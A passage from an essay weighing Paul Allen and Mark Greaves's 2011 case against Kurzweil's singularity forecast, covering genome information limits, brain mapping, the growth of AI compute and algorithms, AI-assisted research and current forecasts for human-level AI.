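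Eighty-two years is 43 million minutes, so the process had become 43 million times faster. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Over fifteen years, processor speed doubled every 18 months and algorithm speed slightly more than once a year.

This example refutes the claim that software in general stands still while hardware improves, but it gives much weaker support to Kurzweil's forecast. The advisers offered it as "just one example". *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a question-and-answer page, points out that they took it from numerical algorithms because improvement in that field can be quantified. A linear program also has an exact definition of the right answer. Researchers already knew in 1988 how to solve the problem and needed only to solve it faster, and the 2003 algorithm finds a plan no better than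 the old one would have found after 82 years. Allen and Greaves had said that running today's software faster is not enough, and a faster algorithm for the same task also only speeds up what software can already do.

An example closer to intelligence would have helped Kurzweil more. Novella had argued the opposite using speech recognition, a field Kurzweil helped pioneer, where accuracy was improving more and more slowly. Neural networks ended that slowdown within a few years. Kurzweil's defence of Watson was more relevant. He denied that the program was narrow, pointing out that it handled puns and metaphors across a huge range of subjects, and stressed that it had acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents. But Watson could only answer questions, so it was weak evidence that such learning would produce general intelligence.

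### How much design the genome can hold

Kurzweil's most original reply is to the claim that evolution has individually refined every circuit in the brain. He calls this "simply impossible" because the genome is too small to hold that much design.

The numbers support him. Suppose the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹. A list giving the target of every connection would therefore need

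10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 trillion bytes

The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, half of which relate to the brain. The list of connections is about nine million times larger than the whole compressed genome, which has only one bit for every 250,000 connections. His estimate of the compressed size has varied (it is 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*), but the conclusion does not depend on it, because even the uncompressed genome has only one bit for every 17,000 connections.

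The genome therefore cannot encode each connection separately. Kurzweil's explanation is that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising circuit, which the genome needs to encode only once. The science writer Matt Ridley, reviewing Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, found this persuasive and noted a study by Van Wedeen of Harvard Medical School in which many of the brain's fibres formed a regular grid.

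Allen was struck by the same puzzle when he founded his institute, calling it "awe-inspiring" that only 30,000 genes could create a brain, according to the Allen Institute's *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research*. In his 2011 article, he credits environmental factors as well as evolution with shaping the brain's circuits, a point Kurzweil does not address in his reply. A short set of rules can produce many different circuits. Harvard researchers traced all the nerve fibres that serve a small ear muscle in mice and found that the same rules had led to a unique wiring pattern in each case, according to Medical Xpress (2009). So the brain's circuits can all differ, as Allen and Greaves say, even though the genome holds no separate design for each.

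Critics had attacked the genome argument a year before Allen's article. After a talk in 2010, journalists reported that Kurzweil had put the brain's design at 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome is the data and not the program. He argued that the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that he estimated would take up about 12 bytes of Kurzweil's code. Biologists learned what RHEB does through experiments on its interactions with other proteins, and they could not have worked this out from its sequence.

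Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome and was only estimating how complex the brain's design is. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not reveal how much information is in the programs that run on it.

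Information theory supports part of Kurzweil's argument. A process can't produce more design information than its starting instructions and inputs contain, however complicated the result looks. The programs in Myers's example come from outside the chip and correspond to what a brain learns. Kurzweil accepts that learning adds a great deal, and says the same is true of AI systems.

Novella doubts that anyone can separate design from learning so neatly. He argues that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment, since the visual cortex needs light to organise itself and the language areas need speech. He also denies that the cortex simply repeats a module, because each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. He thinks the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid matching the field of view, is unusually easy to understand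 and a poor guide to the regions used for abstract thought. These points weaken the 25-million-byte figure as an estimate of the information in a working brain. They count less against the prospect of building AI, because engineers can supply a machine with images and speech too.

Myers's distinction between data and program shows a bigger weakness in Kurzweil's count of a million lines, which omits the program needed to do the cell's work. The length of a description depends on what interprets it, and a living cell, with all its chemistry, interprets the genome. To use those 50 million bytes, an engineer would first have to write that missing program.

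A short design can also be very hard to find. Nobody can find a 16-byte encryption key by trying every possibility, and the number of possible programs 25 million bytes long has about 60 million digits. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a working design for the brain, and researchers cannot learn how to find another from the genome's small size. The complexity brake is a claim about the effort of discovery, so it could hold even if Kurzweil's byte count is correct. He does refute one reason Allen and Greaves gave for it, that scientists face trillions of separately designed parts.

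### Birds, pancreases and aeroplanes

Kurzweil also argues that Allen's complexity brake overstates how much detail a model needs. To model a pancreas, he says, researchers don't have to simulate every organelle, the small working parts inside each cell. They can study one insulin-releasing cell, work out what it does, and apply the result to a large group of such cells. Kurzweil adds that Allen has misdescribed his plan for the brain. He wants to learn how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then use the brain's methods in AI, rather than copy the brain neuron by neuron without understanding it.

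The pancreas analogy shows that a useful model can leave out most of the biology, but it works because physiologists already know what the pancreas does. Some of its cells sense glucose and release insulin, and researchers can measure whether an artificial version does the same. For most of the cortex, nobody in 2011 could state the function so precisely. Kurzweil also concedes part of Allen and Greaves's argument here. If engineers must understand neurons and modules before they can borrow from them, this route requires the prior understanding that Allen and Greaves demanded, and its progress depends on the speed of brain science.

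Others denied that understanding was necessary. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand, though the bird example was meant to rule this out. In *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion of the article, one participant thought Allen was wrong to make replicating human intelligence a condition for the singularity. Kurzweil made a similar point only in passing, remarking that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain performs the same functions. That remark challenges the central premise, that the science must come before the software, more directly than anything he wrote about the genome.

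In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later developed the idea into a general answer to arguments from the brain's complexity. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, so natural selection favored clever mechanisms that fit in a small one. An engineer can just build a larger machine. The brain would therefore look just as intricate whether human-level AI was easy or hard to build, so its intricacy is almost no evidence either way.

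Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. In the late nineteenth century people did not know how birds soared without flapping or kept their balance in the air, and there is still no full theory of flapping flight, but people built aeroplanes anyway. He and an assistant collected figures for the power-to-weight ratio of engines and found that powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that the Wright brothers' experiments determined who would fly first but not in which decade. He suggests that the equivalent of engine power for AI may be the size of a neural network and the length of its training.

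Allen and Greaves were right that an anatomical diagram is not enough to simulate a bird, but people learned to fly without simulating one. The Wrights did need to understand lift and control, which they learned about in a wind tunnel as well as from birds. A weaker version of the 2011 premise therefore still holds: engineers may need to understand something about intelligence in general, even if they can ignore most of the brain. Flight is also only one case, and an easy one to judge, because anyone can see whether a machine stays in the air. Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence and would like a wider study of inventions with counterparts in nature.

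He also says that a sound argument from the brain must name a property of the brain, show that powerful AI probably needs it, and show that researchers will not find a way to produce it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. The variety of the brain's circuits does not meet the second requirement, because Allen and Greaves gave no reason why a machine would need it. Their complaint that AI programs could not generalise does meet it, since a machine without that ability could not do most human work. But their only evidence that generalisation would take many new discoveries was AI's record up to 2011.

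## What has happened since 2011 to hardware, software and brain science

AI's record improved soon after the exchange. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Networks of this kind dated from the 1980s. The researchers improved the method in several ways, but much of the gain came from using 1.2 million labelled pictures and two graphics cards made for video games.

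### Software without a theory of cognition

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, come from the same approach. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have a network assign a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights, or connection strengths, would have altered the prediction error. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens this way. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

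None of this requires knowing how people reason. But neuroscience did supply some of the early ideas. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, proposed the artificial neuron in 1943 as a simplified version of a real one, and studies of the visual cortex in cats inspired the kind of network that won in 2012. Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, also trace reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to experiments on animals, and they expect brain research to keep supplying ideas.

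The later steps drew much less on brain science. Neuroscientists have not found that the brain uses backpropagation. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design most language models now use, in 2017 through work on machine translation. Its "attention" mechanism lets each token draw information from other relevant tokens, but has little in common with human attention beyond the name.

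This counts against Allen and Greaves's premise that the science must come first. Developers still cannot explain in detail how a trained model reaches most of its answers, so they built these abilities before they understood them. The result also fits poorly with Kurzweil's 2005 view that copying the brain's methods was the most compelling route. Allen and Greaves were right that new discoveries would be necessary, and nobody in 2011 forecast the transformer. But the discoveries concerned how to train networks, and researchers made them without first understanding how cognition works.

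Language models also illustrate Kurzweil's genome argument, that a short design can produce an intricate brain. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines and trains a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about 600 lines of code. The resulting 124 million weights take up half a billion bytes, more than ten thousand times as much as the code. Almost everything in the weights comes from the training text. Myers's objection also holds here, because the 600 lines depend on a far larger software library, as the genome depends on the machinery of the cell. The program's length also doesn't show how hard it was to find, since the transformer came 74 years after McCulloch and Pitts's work.

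Of the 2011 complaints, the one about narrowness has held up least well. A current chatbot easily makes Allen and Greaves's inference about the tightrope walker, and the same model can write software, translate and discuss a medical case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. However, mathematics favours AI because a computer can check every attempt,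 which isn't possible in most professional work.

### How much of the growth came from cheaper chips

The two graphics cards of 2012 cost roughly $1,000, the price of the machine in Kurzweil's charts. Frontier models now need far more hardware. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI. At the price-performance of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, $1,000 of hardware running at full speed would need about 90,000 years to do that many. The total is about 25 times what a brain performs in thirty years by Kurzweil's original estimate, and 5,000 times by his newest. Machines have needed far more computation to learn than his comparison with the brain suggested.

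Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the estimated growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the growth came from cheaper chips and three-quarters from higher spending. If budgets had stayed fixed, compute would have grown about tenfold, assuming chips had improved at the recent rate since 2020.

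Better methods matter as well. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023, starting from an established formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that remains however large the model becomes. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of P and D grow exponentially with time, and found the growth rate that best fitted the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly five to fourteen months. They still attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

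Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, after allowing for better data and the extra training after the first stage. The table combines both estimates with the figures for compute. The periods don't match exactly, so the shares are approximate.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share, using Ho and colleagues | Share, using Epoch AI's guess |
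|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49× | 15% | 10% |
| Higher spending | 3.5× | 47% | 32% |
| Better methods and data | 2.8× or 10× | 39% | 58% |

On either estimate, the trend Kurzweil plotted is the smallest of the three. But the rows are not independent, and hardware may account for some of the gain in the last one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed recent improvements from small models one at a time and measured the loss. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold saving. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with compute.

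Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute available in 2023 and estimated that new methods had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 in total. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of this saving on a logarithmic scale. Both save more at larger scales, so a researcher with a 2012 compute budget would gain little from a decade of new methods. Another experimental study, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates progress at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

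The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ calculations to models trained with about a million times more. If the conclusion holds, the history of AI software fits Allen and Greaves's account, because most of the improvement came from a rare and unpredictable advance. Growing budgets would then have turned that advance into what looks like steady exponential progress.

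In Kurzweil's theory, people invest more in computing as it becomes more useful, but his dates depend on how much computing $1,000 buys. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that spending grew 3.5 times a year, it would reach an annual rate of $1.7 trillion by late 2029. Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030, but if budgets stopped growing, training compute would rise only about as fast as chips get cheaper.

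### Does research get harder?

A small change to Kurzweil's own equation expresses the complexity brake. As before, W is knowledge, N is research effort and k is a constant:

dW/dt = k·N·W^(1−b)

When b is zero, the equation is Kurzweil's model, in which better tools make research faster in proportion to what people already know. A positive b means that rising difficulty cancels part of that speedup. The equation is only an illustration, because Allen and Greaves gave no formula and nobody can measure knowledge of cognition in a single number.

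With constant effort, the solution is

W = (W₀^b + b·k·N·t)^(1/b)

so knowledge grows as a power of time and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If effort grows exponentially at rate g, knowledge eventually grows exponentially too, at rate g/b. Kurzweil's double exponential appears only when b is exactly zero. Any positive value, however small, eventually reduces it to a plain exponential, which is what chip prices have followed.

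Chips also provide the best-known measurement of b. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares the steady doubling of transistor density with the research effort behind it. By 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore grew by about 6.7% a year while density grew by about 35%, which gives a b of roughly 0.2. The complexity brake affected even Kurzweil's favourite example, but companies overcame it for forty years by hiring more researchers.

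The same method suggests a stronger brake in AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of this equation. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes compute for experiments, to have tripled each year. These equal growth rates make b about 1, so constant effort would bring only linear gains. Both rates are rough, and faster algorithmic progress would lower b.

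Allen and Greaves were writing about the limits of human researchers, but AI might now do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Gaining one point takes around 15% more efficiency, which makes further progress about 15% harder when b is 1. A model one point better must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

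Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. They combine a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive with the scores of two of the company's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, because people judge such things badly and a 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers slower. They also think each additional point helps more than the last, so progress could soon become self-sustaining.

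Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding code on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But more code does not necessarily mean faster research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

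A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Both findings could be true, since they concern different organisations and DeepMind was measuring results, not the pace of work. DeepMind's own position has also become less clear, because in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. DeepMind's measure, which held steady, is the firmer evidence, but it predates that interview.

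### Maps and models of the brain

Brain mapping has advanced a great deal since 2011, when the only complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult animal was that of the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers had mapped by 1986. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps all 139,255 neurons in the brain of a female fruit fly, with about 50 million connections. Berg and colleagues (2025) mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, about 166,000 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The consortium, of which the Allen Institute was a leading member, had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

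From the worm to the first fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete connectome doubled about every 4.3 years, far slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil found in brain data. At that rate, a human connectome would arrive after 2100. But two maps are too few to establish a trend, and the pace may well increase because AI now traces most of the neurons automatically. AI has helped this field more than recent neuroscience has helped AI.

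The fly also provides some evidence on whether brains repeat their parts. Schlegel and colleagues (2024) sorted its neurons into more than 8,400 types, with an average of about 16 neurons each. The neurons do repeat, as Kurzweil expected, but understanding the fly one cell type at a time would still mean studying thousands of types. Flies have no cortex, so this doesn't test his claim that the human cortex repeats one basic circuit.

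A wiring map alone has not been enough to simulate even the worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm began trying in 2011 and has built detailed models of the body and of single neurons, but no virtual worm with the full behaviour of a real one. Wiring diagrams leave out how strongly neurons affect one another and the chemical signals that spread outside the connections. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these chemical signals. Allen and Greaves had said that a diagram would not explain how the parts interact, and the worm's diagram has not done so in forty years.

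Simulations of the fly have done better on narrow questions. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's brain that used the real connections but gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties. When they activated the taste neurons for sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that the fly needs to start feeding. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system. They did not know how strong its connections were, so they trained the model to detect motion, as engineers train an artificial network. Its neurons then behaved much like those measured in real flies. Both results give some support to Kurzweil's view that a useful model can leave out most of the biology. However, neither model reproduces a whole working fly, and a human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

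### Where 2029 stands

No AI yet meets Kurzweil's definition of AGI, the ability to do any cognitive task an educated human can. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when staff graded the work by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. An educated person might also fail to meet an expert employer's standard, but these weaknesses matter in most office jobs.

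Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It had previously risen by 6 points a year. The forecasters in the AI Futures Project's November update all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a harder standard than Kurzweil's and two years ahead of his date.

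Most forecasters on a larger panel expected a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. This standard is higher than Kurzweil's, since AI falling short in a single occupation would delay the date. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

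The economist John Quiggin remains sceptical. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power", but the post mostly reprints his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, a review he had also reposted as *Singularity review repost* (2012). In it, he argues that the effect of cheaper computing depends on how demand responds. If people buy so much more that total spending rises, computing makes up a growing share of the economy and could speed up growth enormously. If total spending falls, computing becomes nearly free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Quiggin suspected that many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes several times more computation than the last.

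AI has followed this pattern in one respect. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the capabilities index. But the index has no natural unit, and 15 points near the level of a professional may be worth far more than 15 points near the level of a child. A problem that is intractable in theory can also have a good approximate answer. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest tour of 1.9 million cities, where programmers have come within 0.05% of the best possible route. Spending on AI has also risen steeply as computing has become cheaper, and Quiggin himself thought Kurzweil might be right about growth if demand responded in this way.
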